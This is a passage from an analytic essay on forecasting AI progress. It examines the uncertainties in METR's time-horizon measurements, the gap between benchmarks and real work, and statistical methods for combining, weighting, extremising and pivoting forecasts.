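Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost coincided with METR's plot. Human time also predicts difficulty well over the whole range. Using a similar method, *BRIDGE* (2026) found that the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty on METR's data.

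The longest of the 228 tasks took about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen warn that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or steeply with task length beyond that. Suppose AI ability keeps improving at the rate that now doubles the horizon every four months, but each doubling of task length between 40 hours and a working month adds twice the usual difficulty. The horizon would take about 16 months to cross that range instead of eight, and everyone who had extended the current trend would have predicted a one-month horizon about eight months too early.

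### How precise the horizons are

In March 2026, METR (2026) published an analysis by the statistician Alexander Barry of how much its horizons depend on choices of method. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the human times in November. The effects on recent models' 50% horizons are large.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
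| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower | METR |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually 5% to 10% either way for others | METR |
| Random errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible | METR |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Systematic error as large as the differences between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

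When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The model's actual failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks.

Random errors in task lengths also tend to raise the best models' horizons, because the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose length METR has overestimated. Barry found that 80% of single human attempts came within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates came within a factor of four. Correcting for random error would lower a horizon by 30%, and correcting for failed attempts would then raise it by 28% to 47%. The two corrections would roughly cancel, leaving the horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher.

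ErnestScribbler's doubling times hardly changed, so the factor of 2.3 is mainly an error in the level of the horizon. It equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. Skilled people finish sooner, so this would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical worker, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does.

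In METR's note on the limits of its measure, Thomas Kwa passes on a related warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham. The lengths of most of the longer tasks are only estimates, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration of 2025. According to Barry, only about five of the 30 longest tasks have measured human times.

An error in the timing of long tasks would distort the recent slope more than the long-run one. METR's original tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range in length, or about 13.3 doublings. If the error grows steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, it changes the total by one doubling, or 8%. But suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in a year. The one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours. The horizon has then doubled three times instead of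 four, so the doubling time is four months instead of three.

### Different curves through the same data

Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle how the trend will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves to METR's results, all about equally well. The table gives the average dates on which each curve reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals.

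| Assumed growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law, accelerating | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

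Steady doubling and quadratic growth give dates that differ by 10 months for the nearer milestone and 31 months for the further one. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour steady doubling or slight acceleration. Moss added the older data, but the four curves still fitted about equally well. Forecasters therefore have to choose a curve mostly based on their general views about AI, and those who share a view will share its error. Kwa notes that changing the AI Futures Project's assumption about how quickly doublings become easier can move its model's date for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

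Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones reduce the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Moss thought METR had estimated success only on tasks of typical difficulty. METR's researchers replied that their curve already includes this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. Moss accepted that this description of METR's method was wrong but kept the lower estimates. Barry's model of similar data gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, possibly because Barry separated tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times.

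Two careful analyses of largely the same results differ by a factor of roughly 20 at 80% success. Moss calculates that using the lower estimates delays a one-month horizon at 80% by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve. Estimates at 80%, the level the AI Futures Project uses to define an Automated Coder, therefore need much wider error bars than METR's intervals suggest.

### What METR's tasks leave out

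These reanalyses reinterpret METR's results without changing the tasks, so their agreement is no evidence of how well those tasks represent real work. METR acknowledges that most jobs, unlike its tasks, involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. Since May 2026, it has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite.

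Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. If all these horizons double every four months, visual computer use is 21 to 27 months behind the other two. On one set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between AI's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Kwa couldn't explain this result.

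A forum post, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, argues that benchmarks favour AI because people can write an automatic test only if they already know what a solution looks like, and developers can then train models to pass such tests. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows what a solution would look like. The post also questions whether time can measure difficulty across different kinds of task. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to cross the Northwest Passage, but it means little to say that Amundsen's task was three fifths as hard.

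METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested models on some work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, yet the time horizon on checkable tasks was still growing exponentially. A forecaster could therefore have predicted METR's main series correctly and still overestimated how well AI would design research.

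Researchers can't tell from these results how long models will take to catch up. If every model's designs are useless, the results don't show whether the newest models are closer to success than older ones. To estimate the rate of improvement, researchers would need a finer score or results from several generations of models. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted forecasts of very fast AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

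### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using figures on research tasks from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. To compare these with benchmark results, Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons implied by the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long.

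The horizons behind these ratios can be calculated from Naam's other figures. An estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal 80% horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark horizons for the same models would be between six and seven hours.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest update suggests, real work is 18 months behind the benchmark. A factor of 41 makes it 19 months. This would be a serious error in a forecast for 2027, but much smaller than the ratio suggests.

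Naam believes the slope is also wrong, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. The internal horizon would have to double 9.7 times to go from 12 minutes to a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 35 months, compared with 17 months for the benchmark horizon. If the internal horizon doubled only every eight months (an illustrative figure), reaching a working month would take 78 months, and a benchmark-based forecast would be about five years too early.

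OpenAI's other results also suggest a large gap, though perhaps a smaller one. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests an internal 50% horizon of a little under three hours. METR's 50% horizons have been roughly five to ten times as long as its 80% horizons, so a model with a benchmark horizon of six to seven hours at 80% might have one of 30 to 70 hours at 50%. At 50%, the benchmark horizon would then be roughly 10 to 25 times as long as the internal one, a gap of 12 to 17 months at the same doubling time. This calculation is rough, partly because the two internal figures may describe different models.

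The type of work also matters a lot. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single internal horizon therefore depends on how often researchers assign each kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because a system can complete some long tasks while failing on many short ones.

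Naam replied to three objections: that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some internal tasks might be impossible. The index matters because Naam's ratios compare company data with converted scores rather than METR's own measurements of the same models, so any error in the conversion changes the ratios. Anthropic's position is harder to judge because it hasn't published comparable data.

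Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap at 80%. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers give to agents are impossible or faulty. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of METR's original success curve, this alone would make the 80% horizon five times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. METR checks its own tasks for faults, but ordinary work includes some tasks that can't be completed, and people fail at some of it too.

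The two horizons also measure length differently. METR times people who are new to a project and acknowledges that this probably overstates how long an expert would need. If a company counts the time of staff who know its code, the same task looks shorter. The apparent slowdown could also come partly from changes in the work. OpenAI says its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers assign harder tasks as agents improve, their success rate on tasks of a given length can stay the same even though the agents are getting better.

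On this evidence, benchmark horizons overstate what agents can reliably do inside these companies, probably by a factor of ten or more. The exact ratios of 33 and 41 are much less reliable, as is the claim that the gap is growing.

### The defence of the slope

Kwa argues that the slope of the trend was always METR's most important result, because the horizon of any one model is imprecise. It hardly matters whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds when the trend covers several orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in the level of the trend moves a forecast date by less than two years at the original seven-month doubling time.

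The slope has also stayed similar across several changes of method. Moss's model, which differs considerably from METR's, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. In a discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a commenter pointed out that many other success curves still produce an exponential trend. METR found similar growth in other fields, although the levels differed. Its original study also found similar trends on messier and cleaner tasks.

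Some critics think the usual trend understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues against using the same success rate at every task length, and instead compares AI's reliability with people's. Using a stronger human baseline changed the resulting horizons greatly, but moved the estimated date for matching people only from early to late 2026.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* (2026) for the news site Transformer, rejects the argument that other benchmarks support METR's results. He commented there that the others often have the same problems as METR's, including guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and developers who train their models to do well on them. The errors would then be correlated, and agreement among the benchmarks would add little evidence. For instance, *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that a single curve fitted horizons on another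 benchmark from June 2023 to February 2026, but a language model had estimated the human times. Witkin's objection is stronger against using these benchmarks to predict real work than against using them to check METR's arithmetic, since unrelated mistakes in timing tasks would be unlikely to produce the same slope.

The defence would fail if the gap between benchmarks and real work kept growing. Suppose METR's horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, and the gap doubles once a year. The real horizon then doubles only twice a year, or every six months. If the gap doubled every four months, AI wouldn't be improving at real work, even though METR's line was straight. Training aimed at tasks that can be checked automatically could widen the gap in this way, and METR's early finding about messy tasks covers only models released by March 2025.

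To find out, researchers could give successive models the same set of realistic tasks, time people on them, and have experts judge the results. If the measurements were as noisy as those in the earlier example of a bend, researchers would need two years of data, not one, to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of six. Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only the four months from June to October.

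## What diversity of methods gains and what it costs

A flaw in METR's time horizons can't mislead a forecaster who never uses them. But time horizons are some of the best evidence about AI progress, so a forecaster who ignores them may make larger errors of another kind. Whether adding a different method improves an average of forecasts depends on how accurate the method is, how strongly its errors correlate with those of the other methods, and how much weight it gets.

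### Spreading out or using the best evidence

One view is that forecasters should use different methods to keep their average forecast accurate. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, observe that combining forecasts is more valuable when the methods are diverse and their errors are not highly correlated. Davis-Stober and colleagues argue that the best person to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from its members, even if other candidates are more skilled. They compare this to buying an asset because it does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly.

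The opposing view is that everyone should use the best evidence, even if that leads them to make the same errors. In the second section's example, two ideal forecasters who shared everything they knew halved their error variance, even though their errors became identical. People may also be too slow to share. Granovskiy (2015) cites experiments in which people would have been more accurate if they had moved further towards others' estimates.

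The two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose ten forecasters each have an error variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from a series they all use. A new series then becomes available that is just as accurate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

| How the forecasters use the two series | Error variance of one forecaster | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten use only the old series | 1.00 | 0.64 |
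| Five use the old series and five the new one | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| All ten use the mean of both | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Splitting forecasters between the old and new series improves the average as much as pooling the evidence, but pooling also makes each forecaster more accurate. If the series differ in quality, pooling improves the average more, too. For example, if the new series has typical errors twice as large as the old one's, an even split raises the variance of the average to 0.79, which is worse than ignoring the new series. Pooling with suitable weights lowers it to 0.52. Using different evidence therefore matters more to the average than which forecasters use it.

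Splitting up still has two advantages. It can draw on knowledge that is hard to pool, such as a researcher's feel for a field or a theory of how technology spreads. Separate camps also make disagreement visible. With the even split in the table, the two camps' averages would typically differ by about 1.2 doublings, which would show readers that at least one series was misleading. If everyone used both series, each forecast would hide that conflict.

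Readers may not welcome the warning. In a study described in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, participants who saw only consultants' expertise preferred diverse groups, but those who saw only the consultants' predictions put more trust in consultants who agreed.

### The weight a weaker forecast deserves

In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the best way to combine two forecasts whose errors average zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, set out the result. Let σ₁ be the typical error of the better forecaster and σ₂ that of the weaker one, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. If the weaker forecaster gets a weight of w and the better one gets 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

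(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

This is smallest when

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive. The numerator is positive only if ρ is less than σ₁/σ₂. A forecaster whose errors are twice as large as the better one's therefore gets a positive weight only if the correlation is below 0.5.

For example, suppose the better forecaster's typical error is one doubling, the weaker one's is two doublings, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The best weight on the weaker forecast is then 0.6/4.2, or about 14%, which reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.91. Weighting the two equally raises the variance to 1.45, so ignoring the weaker forecaster is better than taking a plain average.

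| Error correlation | Best weight on the weaker forecast | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.80 | 2.05 |

The weight in the last row is negative because, when errors are highly correlated, both forecasters have probably missed in the same direction, and the weaker one has probably missed by more. If the better forecaster predicts a horizon of 160 hours and the weaker one predicts 80, the true horizon is likely to be above 160. The formula gives about 200 hours.

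Equal weights work well only when forecasters are similarly accurate. If the weaker forecaster's errors are 1.2 times as large as the better one's, an equal average beats the better forecaster at any error correlation below 0.65. If they are 1.5 times as large, the correlation must be below 0.25, and if they are twice as large, it must be below −0.25.

A weaker forecaster does less harm to the average in a larger group, where each member's weight is small. The ten forecasters who all use the old series have an error correlation of 0.6, and their average has a variance of 0.64. Adding an eleventh person whose errors are 50% larger, but have a correlation of only 0.2 with each of theirs, lowers the variance of a plain average to just under 0.60. No number of additional forecasters like the original ten could bring it below 0.60.

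The formula can also handle bias if mean squared errors replace the variances and the average product of the errors replaces the covariance. If both forecasters in the worked example are one doubling too low on average, the best weight on the weaker one is still 14%, and the expected squared error falls only from 2 to 1.91. If the weaker forecaster is instead one doubling too high on average, its best weight rises to 32% and the expected squared error falls to 1.18. A second method is therefore most useful when it tends to err in the opposite direction from the first.

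On any single question, even the best combination is often less accurate than the better forecaster alone. In the worked example, if errors follow a normal distribution, the combination with the 14% weight is closer to the truth than the better forecaster on only 55% of questions. *Forecaster diversity and the benefits of combining forecasts* (1995) similarly warns that the benefit of combining can vary considerably around its expected value. A few AI milestones therefore won't show whether a diverse group was worth assembling.

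### Why the best weights are hard to find

To use the formula, analysts have to estimate the forecasters' error sizes and correlation from past forecasts. Radchenko and colleagues show that the weights become unstable when forecasters are about equally accurate and highly correlated. If the weaker forecaster's errors are 1.1 times as large as the better one's, a correlation of 0.85 gives the weaker forecaster a weight of 19%, but a correlation of 0.95 gives it −38%. With only one or two independent occasions for judging AI forecasters, analysts couldn't distinguish between these two correlations.

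Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, calculated that even in favourable conditions, estimating weights for m forecasters from T past occasions raises the expected squared error above that of the best combination, by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. For ten forecasters and 20 occasions, the increase is about 45%. They also examined 6,648 groups of three economists from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, each group with more than 40 periods in common. On new data, a plain average beat the estimated weights in about half the groups.

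They find that when better weights would help a lot, it is often best to discard some forecasts and average the rest. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, dropping the weaker forecaster gives a variance of 1, close to the best possible 0.91. More precise weighting can improve accuracy when there is a long record of past forecasts. Using a European survey of economists, Radchenko and colleagues limited how negative a weight could be, which improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. AI forecasting has no comparable record, so a reader can reasonably drop methods with clear faults and average the others, but has little basis for choosing between weights of 14% and 20%.

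### How the best mix changes with group size

In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page ask which types of forecaster a group should contain. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors are more closely related to each other's than to those of other types. They conclude that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type, while a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance with each other.

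Averaging removes private errors only if there are enough forecasters. Suppose trend forecasters' errors have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with each other. Independent thinkers' errors have a variance of 2 but a covariance of only 0.3, and the covariance between the two groups' errors is 0.2.

| Group size | Best mix | Variance of the best mix | Only trend forecasters | Only independent thinkers |
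|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 trend, 1 independent | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 3 trend, 7 independent | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 21 trend, 79 independent | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

A hundred independent thinkers together forecast much better than a hundred trend forecasters, even though a single independent thinker does worse than a single trend forecaster. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* extends this kind of analysis to biased forecasters and finds that diversity trades off linearly with accuracy in large groups.

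The accuracy of each AI forecast matters more when only a few are combined. There are only a handful of detailed timeline models, so including a poor one for variety could easily make the average worse. A survey of several hundred people can include many inaccurate respondents without much harm to the average, provided that their errors are mostly independent. If they all underestimate AI for the same reason, their errors have a large covariance, even if they know little about METR's graph.

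### When to push a probability away from 50%

Averages of probabilities are often too close to 50%. Extremising corrects this by moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) uses an example about coins to explain when extremising works.

A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it has two heads. Each sees the coin land heads once. A two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads as a fair one, so each forecaster says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so someone who sees only the forecasts can't tell whether to extremise.

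Satopää and colleagues derive how far to go when N forecasters have similar amounts of information. Each knows a fraction δ of everything relevant, and any two share a fraction λ of what they know. The calculation converts probabilities to a probit scale, where 50% is 0, 84% is 1 and 98% is 2, as in the standard deviations of a normal curve. The average on this scale should be multiplied by

γ × √[(1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)], where γ = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ].

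The formula for γ has the same form as the one for the effective number of forecasters, but it uses the overlap in information instead of the error correlation. Suppose three forecasters each know a fifth of the relevant information, start from 50%, and arrive at 70%.

| Overlap in their information | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 60% | 77% |
| Complete | 70% |

Satopää and colleagues used 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 world events to test a version that estimates the overlap from the forecasts themselves. It scored better than three kinds of average. They also report that averages from superforecaster teams often need little or no extremising, because team members are well informed and share what they know.

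Many AI forecasters have read the same METR report. If three of them say 70% because of it, and 70% is correct, extremising their combined forecast to 99% would raise the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%. Extremising makes more sense if an expert on chip supply, a lab employee and an economist each reach 70% from separate information.

### Asking forecasters to predict each other

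An average of point forecasts can also give public evidence too much weight and private evidence too little, because everyone's forecast includes the public evidence. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll propose a correction they call pivoting, which uses each person's own forecast and their guess at the average of everyone else's.

Suppose public evidence suggests a time horizon of 80 hours and the truth is 320, two doublings higher. Each person in a large group also has private evidence that is right on average, and gives it a weight of 40%. Their average forecast is 0.8 doublings above the public figure, or 139 hours. Each person expects others to have private evidence too, but can only guess what it is from their own, so their guesses of the average forecast stay closer to the public figure and average 100 hours. The actual average forecast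 is therefore higher than the group expected, in the direction of the truth.

The simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds this gap, measured in doublings, to the average forecast once, which gives 194 hours. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes adding the gap twice, which gives 271 hours. Rilling proves that, under the model's assumptions and in a large group, this is the largest fixed correction whose expected squared error is never higher than that of the plain average.

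Across 12 sets of experimental data, Rilling's method had smaller errors than the plain average every time. The size of the improvement varied widely.

| Task | Typical error of the average | With the minimal pivot | With Rilling's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Bias of a coin, when some people saw extra flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Basketball tournament, last 16 teams | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
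| Basketball tournament, last 64 teams | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The method reduced errors by just 1% to 3% on the basketball games, which were the only future events among these tasks. It worked much better on the coins, where the experimenters had given people separate private evidence.

Pivoting corrects the excessive weight that forecasters give a shared trend, but it can't recover information that almost nobody has. Suppose one forecaster in twenty works at an AI company and knows about a new training method. The public trend implies 80 hours, the true figure is 640, and the insiders give their private evidence half the weight. The average forecast is 84 hours, and pivoting with Rilling's method raises it to only 93. If nobody knows about the training method, people's forecasts match their guesses about others' forecasts, so pivoting changes nothing and the error in the trend remains.

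### Publishing inputs and counting a trend once

Forecasters can help their readers more by publishing what their forecasts rely on. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) shows that this information can be impossible to recover otherwise. In its example, a yes-or-no question starts at 50%, and three independent pieces of evidence, A, B and C, each point to the right answer 75% of the time. One expert sees A and B, and the other sees B and C.

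If B points to "yes" while A and C point to "no", each expert sees one piece on each side and says 50%. Someone who saw all three would say 25%. If all three pieces point the other way, both experts again say 50%, but the right answer is 75%. A reader who sees only the forecasts can't tell these cases apart, even after learning which pieces each expert saw and how reliable they are. If the experts publish the evidence, the reader can count B only once and reach the right answer.

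Publishing also lets outsiders look for mistakes that would affect every forecaster. ErnestScribbler released the code for the November reanalysis of METR's human times and asked METR for the data needed to test a remaining bias. Fithian suggests publishing the horizons with plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. These steps reduce the common error only if someone finds a flaw and forecasters then correct their numbers.

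Once readers know the inputs, they can average the forecasts within each method and then average the methods. Suppose eight people extend the same trend, and their errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.6. Two others use separate methods with unrelated errors. If the two are as accurate as the rest, a plain average of all ten has an error variance of 0.44. Giving each of the three methods a third of the weight reduces this to 0.29.

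But counting the trend once gives two thirds of the weight to the two people who don't use it. If their typical errors are twice as large as those of the people who do, the variance rises from 0.50 with a plain average to 0.96. Counting the trend once helps only if their errors are less than about 1.3 times as large.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters, who often expected slower AI progress than the trends implied, had the largest errors. Treating all forecasts based on the same trend as a single forecast would have given more weight to some of the worst forecasts of that period. The same change might help after a slowdown in compute. A reasonable compromise is to count copies and close variants of a model as one forecast, without automatically giving every remaining method equal weight.

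### Forecasting before looking at other forecasts

The best test of recording an independent impression before deferring to others comes from forecasts of company earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) studied forecasts of 1,317 earnings announcements on Estimize, a website where users predict companies' quarterly results. Users who looked at others' forecasts became more accurate individually but made the group average less accurate.

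Users chose whether to look, so this comparison could have been misleading. Da and Huang ran an experiment in which randomly selected users had to forecast before they could see the page with other people's numbers. They matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a different user who could see the page. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements. If the two averages were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to the blind forecasts would occur about 2% of the time.

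In an Estimize pilot covering 13 companies, users could revise their blind forecasts immediately after seeing the page with the existing average. When revising, they gave that average a weight of about 53%. The average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, and less accurate for two. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015.

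Recording independent impressions may improve AI forecasts less than earnings forecasts. Someone predicting a retailer's earnings may have noticed how busy its shops are, whereas many AI forecasters have little beyond public data. Ten people who consult METR's graph separately will still share its errors. Recording independent impressions keeps people from discarding what they privately know, which reduces the error that copying adds, but it doesn't correct errors in the sources everyone has read.

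Forecasters can still benefit from talking to each other. Delaware Public Media describes an experiment in which the average of four small groups' joint estimates was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual estimates. The benefit didn't extend to questions the groups hadn't discussed. In a follow-up with 100 students, the groups most often reported that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. In a theoretical model by Fernandes, exchanging forecasts distorts the average least when everyone consults the same number of people, and most when everyone consults one central person. A sensible order is therefore to write down a forecast, discuss the reasons, and then publish both the original and revised numbers.

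### Putting a probability on a bend

A forecaster who extends a trend can also state how likely it is to speed up or slow down. Suppose the time horizon is now five hours, and someone forecasts it a year ahead. They give a 70% chance that it keeps doubling every seven months, a 20% chance that the doubling time falls to four months, and a 10% chance that it rises to 14 months. Measurement adds a typical error of 0.3 doublings.

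| Forecast for the end of the year | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues for certain | 16 hours | 12 to 23 hours |
| The trend may bend | 17 hours | 9 to 46 hours |

If the faster trend occurs, the horizon reaches 40 hours. Only the forecast that allows for a bend includes this outcome, but the two medians are almost equally wrong. People who allow for a bend in this way will still make similar errors, here of about 1.2 doublings, much as Cotra and Todd did with forecasts between two trends.

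So this remedy mostly widens the stated uncertainty. That is still worth doing, because a company or government preparing for 9 to 46 hours will plan differently from one preparing for 12 to 23. The remedy reduces the error that the forecasts share only if the probabilities come from evidence about future changes in the trend, such as chip orders or the results of a new training method.

Forecasters could make their estimates more useful by also publishing separate dates for different rates of compute growth. If ten people each say when a milestone will arrive if growth continues at its current rate and when it will arrive if growth halves, a reader with better information about chips can apply new probabilities to all ten forecasts. With only a single date from each person, the reader would have to guess how much of a slowdown each forecaster had assumed.

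### Adding different data

New data can reduce the shared error directly. In the example with two equally good series, using both cut the shared variance from 0.6 to 0.3. A third would reduce it to 0.2. The gain is smaller if the series have related faults, for instance because they all use tasks that computers can score. If the errors of the two series have a correlation of 0.5, the shared variance falls only to 0.45.

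Another coding benchmark could correct mistakes in how METR timed its tasks, but would probably share METR's bias towards work with clear instructions. A study that follows real projects at several companies would have different faults, so it could add more information even if its results were noisier. Uplift and revenue data can help in the same way, as long as forecasters don't feed them through one model of future compute and then count the results as separate evidence.

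The time-horizon series will deserve less weight relative to other evidence if it becomes less precise as capabilities get harder to measure, a problem that Kinniment and colleagues report. It may still be the most convenient number to quote.

New data help less if every forecaster abandons the old data to use them. If ten forecasters all switch from one series to another that is equally good, the shared variance is still 0.6. METR's assessment of Anthropic added information that the time horizons didn't contain, but it also gave Lifland and colleagues and many other forecasters a new source of shared error. A comparable assessment of Google DeepMind or OpenAI would reduce that error more than another forecast based on Anthropic would.
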